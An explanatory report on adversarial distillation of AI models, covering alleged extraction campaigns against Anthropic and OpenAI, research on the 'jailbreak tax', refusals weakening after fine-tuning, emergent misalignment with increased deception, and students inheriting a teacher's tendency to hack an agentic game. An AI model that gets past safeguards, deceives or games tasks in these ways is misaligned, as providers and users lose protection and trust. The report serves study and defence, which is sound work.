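Anthropic relied in February on IP addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, information from other companies that had seen the same actors to identify who sent the requests. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, matched Moonshot's traffic to the public profiles of senior staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with the company's published product plans. If this evidence was consistent, the attribution is probably sound. Outsiders cannot check this, because Anthropic published none of the underlying data.

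OpenAI disclosed even less. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, points out that the company cited no technical evidence for naming Moonshot and declined to share more "for security reasons". That reason is fair, because a collector who learns how a provider recognised him can change his behaviour. But the secrecy also means nobody outside OpenAI could discover a mistake in the attribution.

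Providers rarely see a rival's training. Anthropic states as fact that Alibaba distilled Claude into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 but doesn't explain how it knows. It says only that Zhipu "likely" used the outputs in training. Of the campaigns in the September report, SenseTime's gave Anthropic the best opportunity to see the training itself. Anthropic says that SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs, in which case Claude would have received the code and perhaps the results.

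#### Where the accounts disagree

Public accounts differ on which Claude models Moonshot copied. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Moonshot extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train Kimi K3, as Kratsios had claimed in July. In its own report, published two days after the agencies' statement, Anthropic says that only one of its misuse cases involved Fable or its more powerful relatives, and the case it describes is Zhipu's. It also says that the vast majority of the customer requests Moonshot forwarded in one ten-day period went to Opus. These accounts don't necessarily conflict, because the agencies may have sources that Anthropic lacks, and Anthropic presents its cases as examples. But Anthropic hasn't published support for the claim about Fable, which is the most prominent version of the charge.

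The advisory also has problems with dates. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after that period and months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they don't say so. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which is open-weight. It can be distilled without deception, so a model's presence on the list doesn't by itself indicate wrongdoing.

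The surge of extraction attempts in OpenAI's disclosure came on 24 and 25 July, after Moonshot had presented Kimi K3 on 16 July. Data from the surge can't have gone into the model that Moonshot had already released, though data from the smaller number of requests from 1 July onwards might have. When reporters asked in July whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "too early" to tell, according to Tom's Hardware.

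#### A model that calls itself Claude

Outsiders can examine the accused models. *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, an article on the Russian news site The Insider, mentions a screenshot in which K3 introduces itself as Claude. It also mentions a statistical analysis in which Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, found that K3 did so in a significant share of its answers.

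A student could easily pick up this habit from Claude's rollouts, but it could also learn it from the many Claude conversations posted online, which end up in other companies' training data without any covert campaign. Anthropic's allegations suggest another explanation. If Moonshot was passing some Kimi customers' requests to Claude, a person who asked "Kimi" for its name may have received a truthful answer from Claude. Anyone with K3's weights can rule this out by running the model themselves, but Moonshot hadn't yet released them when Greenblatt published his analysis.

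### The replies

Moonshot answered the rumours about K3 on 21 July, the day before Kratsios' post. Li (2026), in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*, reports that Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, denied that K3 was a distilled replica of existing models and credited its performance to original work on the architecture. He named a training method that he says gets twice as much out of the same data, a technique that helps the model with very long tasks, and another that improves how information passes between its layers.

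All this could be true of a model that had also learned from Claude. Huang's techniques make a model cheaper to train and run, whatever text it learns from. Developers usually add a teacher's rollouts late in training, through SFT. Huang's denial that K3 is a copy is narrower than a denial that Moonshot ever trained on Claude's outputs. He spoke weeks before Anthropic and OpenAI published their figures, so he wasn't responding to them. Johnson's article on OpenAI's accusation includes no reply from Moonshot, although his publication asked for one.

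China's Ministry of Commerce replied to the American agencies on 9 September. According to eSecurity Planet, it said that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral technique. The agencies accept the second point, and the ministry's general denial doesn't address their specific allegations. Anthropic's September report includes no responses from the companies it accuses.

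Some of the scepticism comes from people with no connection to Moonshot. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes researchers who said the American government had shown no evidence for its claim about K3. Some of them pointed to the model's technical innovations instead. That was in July, and Anthropic has since published much more about Moonshot, though still nothing that outsiders can verify.

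### How much distillation explains

The NSA, CISA and FBI think Chinese models are good because of distillation. In the advisory, they call it the "core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy. They base this on the size and sophistication of the campaigns, but even if every accusation were accurate, it wouldn't follow that distillation explains the models' quality. The agencies also say DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million for training a model is misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the extracted data.

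The size of a collection campaign is weak evidence that a laboratory depends on the data. A laboratory may run a huge campaign because the data are essential, or because they are cheap and somewhat useful. Distinguishing the two requires knowing what else the laboratory trained on and how its model would have performed without the teacher's outputs. The advisory's discussion of attribution provides neither. In February, Anthropic made the milder claim that Chinese laboratories' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It used this claim to defend export controls on chips, which it has long supported, arguing that if the progress comes from extraction, it doesn't show that the controls have failed.

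Lambert disagrees with both. In his response to the February disclosure, published on Interconnects, he dismissed DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as negligible for a model the size of DeepSeek's and probably the work of a small team. He took Moonshot and MiniMax more seriously because, at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, they would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. The SFT dataset for Olmo 3 had 20 billion, and Lambert thinks a developer could reasonably use ten times as much. He concluded that the data could "meaningfully improve" the later stages of training, but he wouldn't call distillation a crucial factor in the laboratories' abilities.

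According to Lambert, researchers often find that outputs from a strong teacher model make a student model worse, for reasons that are hard to predict, so a laboratory needs skill to benefit from them. He also argues that the best models now depend on large-scale reinforcement learning (RL). Most of the computing power for RL goes to generating the student's own attempts, which another company's model can't do for it. Lambert points out that the Chinese laboratories' published research shows excellent systems for RL.

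Lambert thinks distillation has some value to Chinese companies. A laboratory that has no training process for some skill can catch up quickly by copying a model that has it. Chinese companies are also short of advanced chips, and paying for a model's outputs lets them use someone else's. He expects that they find it much easier to access a banned service than to smuggle in tens of thousands of chips.

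The September figures weaken part of Lambert's case. Under his assumptions about length, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, or 75 to 190 times Olmo 3's SFT dataset. That may be much too high. The agencies' phrase about billions of tokens in millions of exchanges suggests closer to 1,000 tokens each, although the wording is too loose for a calculation. Alibaba may also have used many of the exchanges for cleaning and grading. Even at 1,000 tokens each, Alibaba alone would have collected as much text as Lambert's lower estimate for Moonshot and MiniMax combined.

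His point about RL holds for the student's own attempts, but a teacher can help prepare the tasks and the software environments the student works in. Anthropic says that Zhipu used Claude to write tasks and tests, Xiaomi used it to reconstruct programmers' working environments, and Alibaba used it to develop environments for RL. In DeepSeek's case, Lambert thought it very unlikely that Claude was grading answers during a live training run, because the requests came from so many scattered accounts. But the work Anthropic describes in September doesn't have to happen during a run.

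Lambert's conclusion has support from inside an American laboratory. Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's work on "strategic futures", attacked Kimi K3 in July because he thinks open-weight models reduce the returns on frontier research. Yet Li reports that Ball also acknowledged that distillation couldn't account for the model's performance. Ball made the remark in a public post, not an analysis, but he had no obvious reason to flatter Moonshot.

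The published evidence fits Lambert's view better than the agencies'. It supports the claim that several Chinese laboratories collected Claude's outputs by the million, and makes it likely that some of their models are better at coding and agentic work as a result. Nobody has published a measurement of how much better they are. Measuring this would require training the same model twice, once with Claude's outputs and once without, and only the accused companies could do that with their own models. Other researchers can run the same comparison on smaller models.

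## Experiments on the capability a student gains

OpenAI has trained the same model twice in this way to answer the narrower question of how much more a student learns from the teacher's exact reasoning than from the material any customer can see. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, describes this internal study of how cyber capability passes from teacher to student.

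### Two students from one pretrained model

Every training run began with the same pretrained model. One student learned from what customers normally see (the final answer, a summary of the reasoning and the record of tool use), while the other learned from the exact reasoning. According to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), the teacher had worked on coding and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI's models do such work for customers every day, so the data resembles what a collector would get by bypassing the controls that hide reasoning, without ever being refused.

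This comparison is closer to a real collector's choice than Shen and colleagues' deletion experiment is, because the student that doesn't get the exact reasoning still gets a summary of it.

The students first went through SFT and then some RL. After the RL, the result depended on test-time compute, meaning how much computation a model may spend on a problem when someone uses it. A model with a larger budget can reason for longer before it has to answer. OKDiario reports these results:

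| Training so far | Compute allowed at test time | Student ahead |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Not specified | Exact reasoning, usually |
| SFT, then RL | The largest amount tested | Exact reasoning |
| SFT, then RL | Less than that | Visible material only |

Other accounts leave out the last row. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that the advantage persisted "at higher inference budgets" after RL, but doesn't mention what happened at lower ones. It adds that the tests were cybersecurity benchmarks. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, calls the RL "lightweight" and gives no condition. Someone who read only these two accounts would think that exact reasoning always produces the better student.

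RL lets both students work out their own ways of reasoning, which should shrink the first student's lead but doesn't explain why it fell behind. A likelier cause is the length of its reasoning. A student that has copied a strong model's full reasoning probably reasons at length itself, and if the budget is small, it may run out before it reaches an answer. A student that has seen only summaries may have learned to be brief. Counting how often each student hit the limit would test this explanation.

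Which row matters most depends on who uses the student. Someone who wants quick answers from a cheap model would be better off with the student trained without the hidden reasoning. The middle row matters most for an attacker trying to break into a valuable target, who can let a model reason for a long time. That row is also the least well supported of the three, since it rests on the top of the tested range, and the lead might or might not keep growing with more compute.

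OKDiario reports that OpenAI concluded that protecting reasoning can limit the transfer of the ability to carry out cyberattacks. The results are consistent with that, but they don't support a general claim that it will. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to hide its models' reasoning, regardless of what the students learned.

None of these press accounts names the benchmarks, identifies the two models or gives a score, so the lead after SFT could be one percentage point or twenty. They also don't say how many times OpenAI repeated the training, which matters a good deal when the winner changes with the test budget.

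The result also may not carry over to actual campaigns, because OpenAI owns the teacher and could give its student all of the teacher's reasoning in the original wording. A collector gets reasoning only from the attempts that succeed. For a given number of tasks, the study therefore probably shows roughly the most that stolen reasoning could add.

### How much of the gain comes from the teacher

The difference between OpenAI's two students excludes any gain they share. Both learned from a strong teacher's answers and tool use, and both may have become much better at cybersecurity tasks than the pretrained model. That shared gain matters more than the difference to a provider deciding what to let customers see, because it comes from material the provider already gives them.

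Measuring the capability a student gains requires a third student that has no stronger teacher. A self-distilled student, which learns from its own outputs, is the obvious choice. If it improves as much as the others, the training mostly taught it to use abilities it already had.

Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, report that their self-distilled model matched the financial reasoning score of one distilled from a more advanced Chinese model. One of their models, built on OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, scored 83.61 percent on a financial reasoning test, against 81.93 percent for Kimi K3. The work comes from CTGT, which offers AI for finance and has an interest in showing that customers don't need a larger teacher. Finance questions may also suit self-distillation especially well, if the student already has the knowledge and needs practice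 in applying it. Training a model on its own outputs can't add facts it lacks. Still, the result is a good reason not to attribute all of a student's gains after distillation to its teacher.

Developers may find it hard to tell how much of a model's capability comes from distilled data and how much from their own pretraining. In a speech on 3 December 2026, Zhu Wenjia, who is responsible for post-training (the stages after pretraining) of large models at ByteDance, gave this as a reason for the company not to distil. He said that adding a few trillion tokens of high-quality distilled data in post-training makes a model much more capable very quickly, but that the team can then no longer tell whether its pretraining was any good. The full speech appears in IT之家's *字节朱文佳回应“Seed 为何不蒸馏* (2026).

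Zhu Wenjia was defending his company's strategy, and he cited no experiment. But he concedes that distillation works and is the quickest way to get a strong model out within months, an advantage his company says it has given up. The quantity he mentions is about what Alibaba's alleged campaign would have yielded if each exchange were as long as Lambert assumes.

He expects distilled data to become less valuable because models will do more of their thinking in internal states that nobody can read as text, and the reasoning that collectors can still get will be stranger and less useful. If he is right, OpenAI's comparison between exact reasoning and summaries applies to current models but may not hold for later ones.

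### Harmless data and dangerous skills

OpenAI's student models learned from defensive work, while the company's worry is about attacks, but the skills overlap a great deal. A model that can find a flaw for a program's owner to repair can also find it for someone who wants to exploit it, and both tasks require reading unfamiliar code, running tools and recovering from mistakes. Training on the collected text can therefore make a student more dangerous even if the text contains nothing harmful.

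Anthropic makes a stronger claim, that distillation can raise biological and cyber capability even when the collected exchanges contain little on those subjects. OpenAI's study doesn't test this claim because its training data included defensive cybersecurity.

How worrying the claim is depends on how much the students improved and on what "little" means. If one exchange in a hundred concerned biology, a campaign the size of the one that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba would contain about 1.5 million exchanges on biology, and it would be no surprise if a student trained on them improved in the subject. It would be much more serious if students improved without training on any biology exchanges, because providers couldn't prevent that by watching for sensitive subjects. Anthropic also has an interest in the answer, since it has asked governments to treat distillation as a security problem.

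Other experiments provide some independent support. In work by Mansurov and colleagues, student models gained some scientific knowledge from text on other subjects, although their teacher models had trained on the test questions. Researchers also reported in January 2026 that open-weight models gained capability from outputs that a stronger model's safeguards had allowed.

A student could plausibly gain cyber skills from harmless programming exchanges, since hacking is largely programming. Biology is less clear. A model needs some general skills to be useful there, such as reading a scientific paper or planning an experiment, and a student could learn these from harmless chemistry or even data analysis. It also needs specific knowledge, which a student seems less likely to learn from exchanges about other subjects. A test that scored general skills and specific knowledge separately would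 show which of them distillation improves.

A student model can be useful to attackers even if it is weaker than its teacher. Anthropic says that the criminals and spies in its cyber cases from December 2025 to August 2026 used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and that it found no malicious cyber activity on its stronger Fable and Mythos models. In one of these cases, intruders whom Anthropic links to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A student only as capable as Haiku, Sonnet or Opus would be useful to such people, and if they ran it on their own machines, no provider could stop them by banning their accounts.

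### Whether jailbroken answers are good training data

These results all concern answers that the teacher gave without a jailbreak. The 5,000 recovered answers in the invented example may be worse, because a jailbreak changes the input, often heavily, and the model has to process those changes as well as answer the question.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave this loss its name and a definition:

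jailbreak tax = (B − J) / B

B is the model's accuracy on a set of questions when nothing stops it from answering. J is its accuracy on the questions for which the jailbreak produced an answer. If a model gets 80 percent right normally and 60 percent right when jailbroken, the tax is 25 percent. Because J leaves out questions on which the jailbreak failed, the tax measures the quality of the answers, not how often the jailbreak works.

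Measuring J on truly harmful requests is difficult, because someone has to know whether the instructions for a weapon are correct. Nikolić and colleagues instead made models refuse harmless questions. They told some models to decline a subject such as mathematics, and fine-tuned others to do so. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on its existing refusals and reworded school mathematics problems to seem to be about bombs or other harmful things. Claude refused 92.8 percent of the reworded problems. To make sure that rewording hadn't made the problems unsolvable, the team wrote another version about unicorns and magic potions, and kept only problems that the model could solve in that form.

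The team then tried eight jailbreaks on these models. The loss of accuracy ranged from little or nothing to 92 percent of the original, and jailbreaks that succeeded about equally often could reduce accuracy by very different amounts. A low refusal rate after a jailbreak is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the answers a collector gets. The jailbreaks that caused little or no loss suggest that teaching these models to refuse left their ability almost intact and only kept them from using it.

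Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) repeated the measurement on newer models in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of science questions, mostly in biology. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the five, lost an average of 33.1 percent of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6, when allowed its longest reasoning, lost 7.7 percent. Some jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy, and others reduced it by about a third.

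The trend is bad news for providers because the strongest teachers lose the least ability when jailbroken. On all five tests, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 still did better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on a loss of ability when arguing that a model is safe to release. The researchers work for the company whose safeguards they were testing, so they had no obvious motive to exaggerate how well jailbreaks work.

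Two features of their method probably make the losses look small. For each jailbreak, the team posed the questions in ten ways and counted only the best result. The questions were also multiple-choice, so a model could get some right by guessing, which wouldn't help a collector who wants a complete rollout.

Longer tasks may suffer more. Across the five models, the average loss was 21.8 percent on the test that demanded the most reasoning and 12.0 percent on the one that demanded the least. In a preliminary experiment on an agentic task, a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 lost 40 percent on average. Zhu and colleagues suggest that small errors build up from step to step, though they didn't test this. Simple arithmetic shows that it could happen. Suppose that an agent needs 35 steps in a row to go right, and that a jailbreak makes each step 1.5 percent less likely to do so. Its chance of finishing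 the task then falls by the factor

0.985³⁵ ≈ 0.59,

which is a loss of about 41 percent. Real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, so the true relation is looser. But collectors mostly want agentic work, and for them the 40 percent may be a better guide than the 7.7, even though it comes from a single early experiment.

To see what such losses would do to a dataset, return to the 5,000 recovered answers and suppose that the teacher would normally get 80 percent of them right:

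| Accuracy lost to the jailbreak | Correct answers among the 5,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 4,000 |
| 7.7% (Opus 4.6, average) | 3,692 |
| 33.1% (Haiku 4.5, average) | 2,676 |
| 40% (preliminary agentic test) | 2,400 |
| 92% (worst case in 2025) | 320 |

The percentages come from different tests, so the table shows only the rough scale. In most rows the collector keeps more than half of the correct answers.

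An answer's accuracy isn't the same as its value for training. If failed rollouts are useful outside coding too, a wrong answer from a jailbroken teacher may still be worth having. A correct answer may be less useful if its wording or format carries traces of the jailbreak, because a student would learn those too. A collector can throw out wrong answers where a program can check them, as it often can with code. In laboratory biology, nobody can check an answer without doing the experiment, so the errors would stay in the data.

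Settling the matter would require training two students from the same base model, one on a teacher's jailbroken answers and the other on answers that a helpful-only version of the same teacher gave to the same requests. The difference in capability between the students would be the jailbreak tax on training data. Both measurements of the tax so far were of the answers themselves rather than of students trained on them. Neither covers attempts to extract hidden reasoning, the most common target in the campaigns that providers have reported.

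### What blocking refused answers can achieve

If most jailbroken answers are usable, a provider that prevents them deprives a collector of usable training data. In the invented example, this would remove more than half of the risky answers. The student would still receive the other 94,000 records, nearly all of which are about ordinary subjects that safeguards aren't meant to block.

Refusals and filters best keep a student model from gaining a dangerous ability when that ability depends on specific information that the teacher knows, the student doesn't, and harmless tasks never involve. They are least effective when a dangerous task uses the same skills as a harmless one. This is mostly the case in cybersecurity, where a provider can't withhold those skills because it can't stop helping people with code.

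That leaves the quantity of data and the hidden reasoning. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the large American developers set up, lists the number of outputs a collector obtains and the computing power available for training among the things that determine a student's capability. Bans and rate limits restrict the number of outputs, but the returns on more data fall quickly. Shen and colleagues' student gained 9 percentage points from its first 400 rollouts and another 13 from the next 15,600. If each doubling of the data from 400 to 16,000 rollouts helped about equally, it added roughly 2.5 points, so a provider that halved the collector's 16,000 rollouts would have reduced the student's total gain by about a ninth.

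## Experiments on the student's refusals and other behaviour

Distillation also changes which requests a student refuses. Most students became easier to jailbreak when Max Zhang and colleagues tried to improve their refusals by training them on the responses of a teacher that refuses well.

### A safe teacher and less safe students

Zhang and colleagues describe the experiment in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*. They sent about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages to o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and recorded its responses. They ran low-rank SFT on three small open-weight chat models, then tested these students on 3,150 harmful prompts from a different collection. GPT-4o judged whether each response was unsafe. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses. Its last column comes from a second experiment,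 in which the students trained only on the teacher's plain refusals.

| Student | Before | After all teacher responses | After plain refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

The teacher gave unsafe responses to 3.1 percent of the test prompts. A student that copied it perfectly would have ended near that rate, but the rates of all three students rose further from it. Repeated runs confirmed the increase for Gemma and Qwen, while Llama's was within the noise. Three larger students, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, also became less safe, with increases of 0.9 to 8.4 percentage points. The three students in the table lost 5 to 8 points on a school mathematics test.

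Zhang and colleagues suggest three causes that reinforce each other. The first is that some of o1-mini's responses discuss a sensitive subject at length but stop short of anything harmful, and a student may learn from them to engage with the subject without learning where to stop. Another model, acting as judge, put a third of the responses in this "boundary" class. The second suggested cause is that students amplify the teacher's own rare failures. The third, which they consider the most important, is catastrophic forgetting, where training on a narrow task erases what a model learned earlier. They cite the loss in mathematics as evidence for it.

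The second experiment supports the first cause. Without the boundary responses, Llama and Qwen became safer than they had been before distillation, and Gemma's decline was less than half as large. However, this run also removed another 9.7 percent of o1-mini's responses, about 2,700, which the judge had placed in a leftover class that covers both garbled text and compliance with the harmful request. If even a few hundred of these were compliant, removing them may have helped as much as removing the boundary responses. The second dataset was also 43 percent smaller, so the students trained for less time.

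Part of the decline may come from better language skills. Before training, Qwen gave an irrelevant or incoherent response to 87 percent of the Swahili prompts, and the test doesn't count such responses as unsafe. Training reduced their number by about a tenth, and unsafe responses rose by a similar amount. Qwen had become better at Swahili, so it could answer harmful requests it had previously failed to understand.

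The experiment also lacks a control group of students trained on harmless text or on their own responses, so it can't show whether o1-mini's responses caused the damage or any fine-tuning would have. Training on another model's refusals can help a student. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports that a small DeepSeek model improved by 14.3 points on safety tests after training on safety data from a Qwen model of similar size. But the Qwen model lost 22.6 points on reasoning tests after training on the DeepSeek model's data.

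### How harmless training erodes refusals

Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data can weaken its refusals. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, found the same in distillation and made a comparison that Zhang's design lacks. Using about 15,000 harmless instructions with reference answers, they trained one copy of each student on the answers alone. They trained another on the same answers and the token probabilities of a larger model in the same family. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks on two sets of harmful requests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench.

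| Student and test | Before | Reference answers only | With a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, HarmBench | 12.2 | 22.5 | 39.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, HarmBench | 11.6 | 13.3 | 19.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, HarmBench | 17.7 | 31.9 | 30.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 28.7 | 30.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 53.2 | 51.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 41.7 | 41.0 |

In three of the six rows, the student without a teacher did slightly worse than the student with one, so ordinary fine-tuning accounts for all of the damage in those rows. In the other three, the teacher added to the damage, most of all for Llama on HarmBench. A teacher's token probabilities may do more harm than its text, since an anonymous paper cited by Zhang and colleagues found a greater loss of safety when students learned from probabilities.

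The format of the training data also affects how much the student's refusals weaken. Chat models normally receive each message inside markers that show who is speaking. When Budathoki and colleagues trained without these markers, most of the damage disappeared from the standard tests, although Llama's figure on HarmBench still rose to 29.8 percent. They suggest that developers distil without the markers and deploy with them, but their further tests make this look less promising. For the Gemma student trained without markers, successful attacks on SORRY-Bench rose from 16 to 19 percent when the requests came in chat format, but from 20 to 41 percent when they came as plain text. The training had weakened refusals mainly for plain-text requests, while the standard test used chat format.

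Much less data can be enough to weaken refusals. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, started with models that complied with almost no harmful requests. After the models were trained on 100 harmless examples, the rate of successful attacks reached as much as 85.7 percent, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10 percent. Randomly chosen examples, and even examples whose effect on the weights conflicts little with safety, did damage comparable to that of the few unusual, high-conflict examples that earlier researchers had blamed.

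They think the model still recognises harmful requests but no longer refuses them as a result. When they decoded the model's internal state layer by layer, the signal for refusing still grew towards the last layers, but the signal for complying now grew earlier and by more. Swapping internal states between the original and the fine-tuned model showed that the final layers determine which signal prevails. This would explain why a small number of safety examples brings refusals back. In other models, fine-tuning may also damage the recognition itself. In students that Budathoki and colleagues trained in chat format, the internal direction that separates harmful from harmless requests had moved, and in Gemma the separation had shrunk by half.

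Some models are less fragile. The control students of König and colleagues kept nearly all their refusals after about 1,000 harmless answers. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, found that ordinary harmless data does comparatively little damage, and that a model that stops refusing harmless requests also stops refusing harmful ones only under certain conditions. Guo and colleagues did their models' safety training themselves, and it may have been shallower than a commercial developer's. They also found that low-rank training protects refusals when the dataset is small but protects them less as it grows. It may therefore give less protection to a collector's student, which may train on far more than 100 examples.

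These results qualify the earlier prediction that the 90,000 harmless records in the invented example would have almost no direct effect on a student's refusals, because training on harmless prompts changed the response to harmful ones. A student can therefore lose refusals even if the collector never deleted a refusal or got around a content control.

Training on harmful data weakens refusals more reliably than training on harmless data. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), low-rank training on harmful examples raised the rate of successful attacks on Qwen2.5 7B to between 72 and 79 percent, and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model was no more resistant. Training on school mathematics, one of the harmless comparisons, also weakened refusals.

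### Narrow data and broad misbehaviour

Training on harmful examples may also change behaviour other than refusals. In emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues described in 2025, a model that learns bad behaviour in one narrow subject starts to behave badly in others. For instance, a model trained to give harmful medical advice might begin to deceive people about unrelated matters. This matters for distillation because many of the answers obtained through a jailbreak are harmful, and the student is trained on them.

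Many models don't show emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open-weight models and found it consistently in two, both very large. Model size accounted for about 45 percent of the variation in severity (a correlation of 0.67). A later study, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), trained eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and found no clear relationship with size. The effect of size remains an open question, because 12 models are few for estimating a correlation and the later study trained each of its 104 combinations of model and dataset only once.

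The two studies' results may also differ because misalignment is hard to measure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* points out that a single misalignment rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the test questions. Models with similar overall rates misbehaved in different ways, and a low rate sometimes hid a large change in one kind of behaviour. Deception increased most consistently. All eight models also became less coherent and some less capable, so general damage from training may explain some of the bad answers.

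Misalignment also depends on how long the training lasts. The models in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping between the two avoided misalignment in most cases and kept over 90 percent of the gain on the task. With commercial models, which outsiders can fine-tune only through the provider's service, a lower learning rate (smaller changes to the weights at each step) removed 76.5 percent of the misalignment. Cleaner pretraining data seems to help less. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an experiment in which misalignment appeared with all four sets of pretraining data, including the one that had produced the best-behaved model.

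Apparent cures can hide the problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested three of them:

- mixing harmless examples into the harmful data
- training the model afterwards on helpful and honest answers
- inoculation prompting, in which the training prompts ask for the bad behaviour so that the model associates it with the request

With each of them, the model could pass standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembled the original harmful data or, after inoculation, the inoculating prompt. In the invented example, the 5,000 recovered answers make up about 5 percent of the records in the collector's dataset, so the other 95 percent dilute them. A student trained on this mixture might seem well behaved but misbehave mainly on requests like those whose answers the collector had recovered.

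Another study, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), casts doubt on some quick repairs. A few good examples at first seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once, but much of this apparent repair came from a difference in length between the good and bad examples. After the researchers matched the lengths, they could switch the same models back and forth between good and bad behaviour. They concluded that the effect is more brittle than earlier work implies and depends partly on superficial features of the data.

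It is unclear whether training on jailbroken answers causes emergent misalignment. In these answers, the teacher gives users the harmful content they asked for, so a student could learn to obey harmful requests without learning to deceive or injure people who want honest help. Losing refusals this way would be serious, but it wouldn't be a broad change of character. The question hardly arises for most of the disclosed campaigns, because the collectors wanted coding and agentic work.

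### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Subliminal learning doesn't require harmful examples. In the original experiment, by Alex Cloud and colleagues, a teacher model that preferred a certain animal wrote number sequences, and student models trained on them came to prefer that animal too. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), this worked when teacher and student shared a base model. Cloud and colleagues had a mathematical reason to expect that. If the teacher and student start from the same weights, a small training step towards the teacher's outputs on any subject moves the student's weights in roughly the direction the teacher's had moved.

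If a teacher's traits passed only to students with the same base model, a laboratory that distils a competitor's model would have little to fear, because its student has a different base. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reports a test that supports this restriction. Students trained on numbers generated by a teacher from another model family, with Qwen and OLMo, the Allen Institute for AI's open model, each serving as both teacher and student. The teachers preferred cats, dogs or tigers. Across the six combinations, the student's preference for the teacher's animal rose by at most 1.3 percentage points, and in most of them it fell.

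*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) contradicts this, finding that teacher and student need not share their starting weights, pretraining text, size or architecture. It also found the effect without low-rank training, which suggests that the failure with full training mentioned earlier was specific to those experiments. The safest reading is that a common base makes transfer much easier but isn't required.

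Students can also pick up traits more serious than a favourite animal. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a teacher that tended to cheat at an agentic game by hacking. Its students, trained only on numbers, attempted to hack in 58.3 percent of episodes and won 43.2 percent of games, averaged over three training runs. They scored below their teacher on every trait tested. One ability, predicting the outputs of a small random neural network, transferred significantly only when the students were trained on the teacher's probabilities.

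A student may also pick up a trait similar to the teacher's instead of the same one. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 colour preferences and found that students often shifted towards colours related to the teacher's. Anyone who tests a student only for the exact trait could miss this.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* cites earlier work in which the transfer of a trait depended on the rare positions where teachers with different traits would write different tokens. Leaving the tokens at these positions out of the training mostly stopped the transfer. A collector can't easily do this with a commercial teacher, because finding the positions requires knowing what the teacher would have written without the trait.

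The researchers deliberately gave nearly all of these teachers their traits. Companies try to train bad traits out of the models they sell, so a student of a commercial model might just as easily inherit some caution, as the students of Tang and Yen's more careful teacher did.

### Whether more data strengthens inheritance

The campaigns described earlier involve far more data than most of these experiments. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, tested whether a larger dataset passes on more of a teacher's traits. They told a Qwen2.5 7B teacher to love a certain animal or plant, had it continue short sequences of numbers, and discarded every response that contained anything else. They trained a student on the remaining responses, and a control on as many numbers from the same model without the instruction.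 They then measured how much more the student favoured that animal or plant than the control did.

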